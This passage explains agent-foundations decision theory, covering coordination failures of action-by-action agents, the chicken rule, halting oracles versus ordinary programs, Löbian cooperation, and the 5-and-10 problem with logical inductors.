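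The version that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, without remembering its first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red this time too. It might then prefer to rewrite itself. Demski and his co-authors exclude such cases by assuming that if a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so is each action in that policy. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. They then try narrower assumptions, including "faith in joint argmax", which means faith in the agent's own maximisation.

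These results do not settle whether an agent would keep its chicken rule, because they take as given the expected utility of every policy, including policies the agent is certain it will not follow. The purpose of the chicken rule and exploration is to make those expected utilities meaningful.

### What a halting program cannot have

For one fixed problem, the oracle often only saves the designer from working out how long a proof search must be. In the version of Newcomb's problem where U runs A twice, a long enough search finds the natural proofs without an oracle. Cooperation by Löb's theorem also still works with any large enough search budget.

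An ordinary program cannot match the 2011 agent's central guarantee, that a sound S proves at most one utility for each action. For any program that halts, PA proves which actions it does not take, so the program can only make those proofs too long to find before it acts. An ordinary program also cannot always tell when an action has no provable utility. The 2011 agent uses the oracle to detect this and gives up, while the 2023 program searches forever.

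For reflective oracles, a program can substitute only approximations of unknown accuracy.

It is less clear what could replace the oracle when an agent has to learn what its actions lead to. A commenter on *Two Major Obstacles* argued that the 5-and-10 failure comes from the approximation, not the theory being approximated, since agents with halting oracles avoid it. Someone replied that an inductor can avoid it too, if it gives probability 1 to everything already proved and respects the rules of propositional logic. But that works only because the payoffs in the 5-and-10 problem are easy to prove. Logical inductors are meant for problems where the agent cannot prove the payoffs in time, and the person who replied thought those problems would need new ideas.
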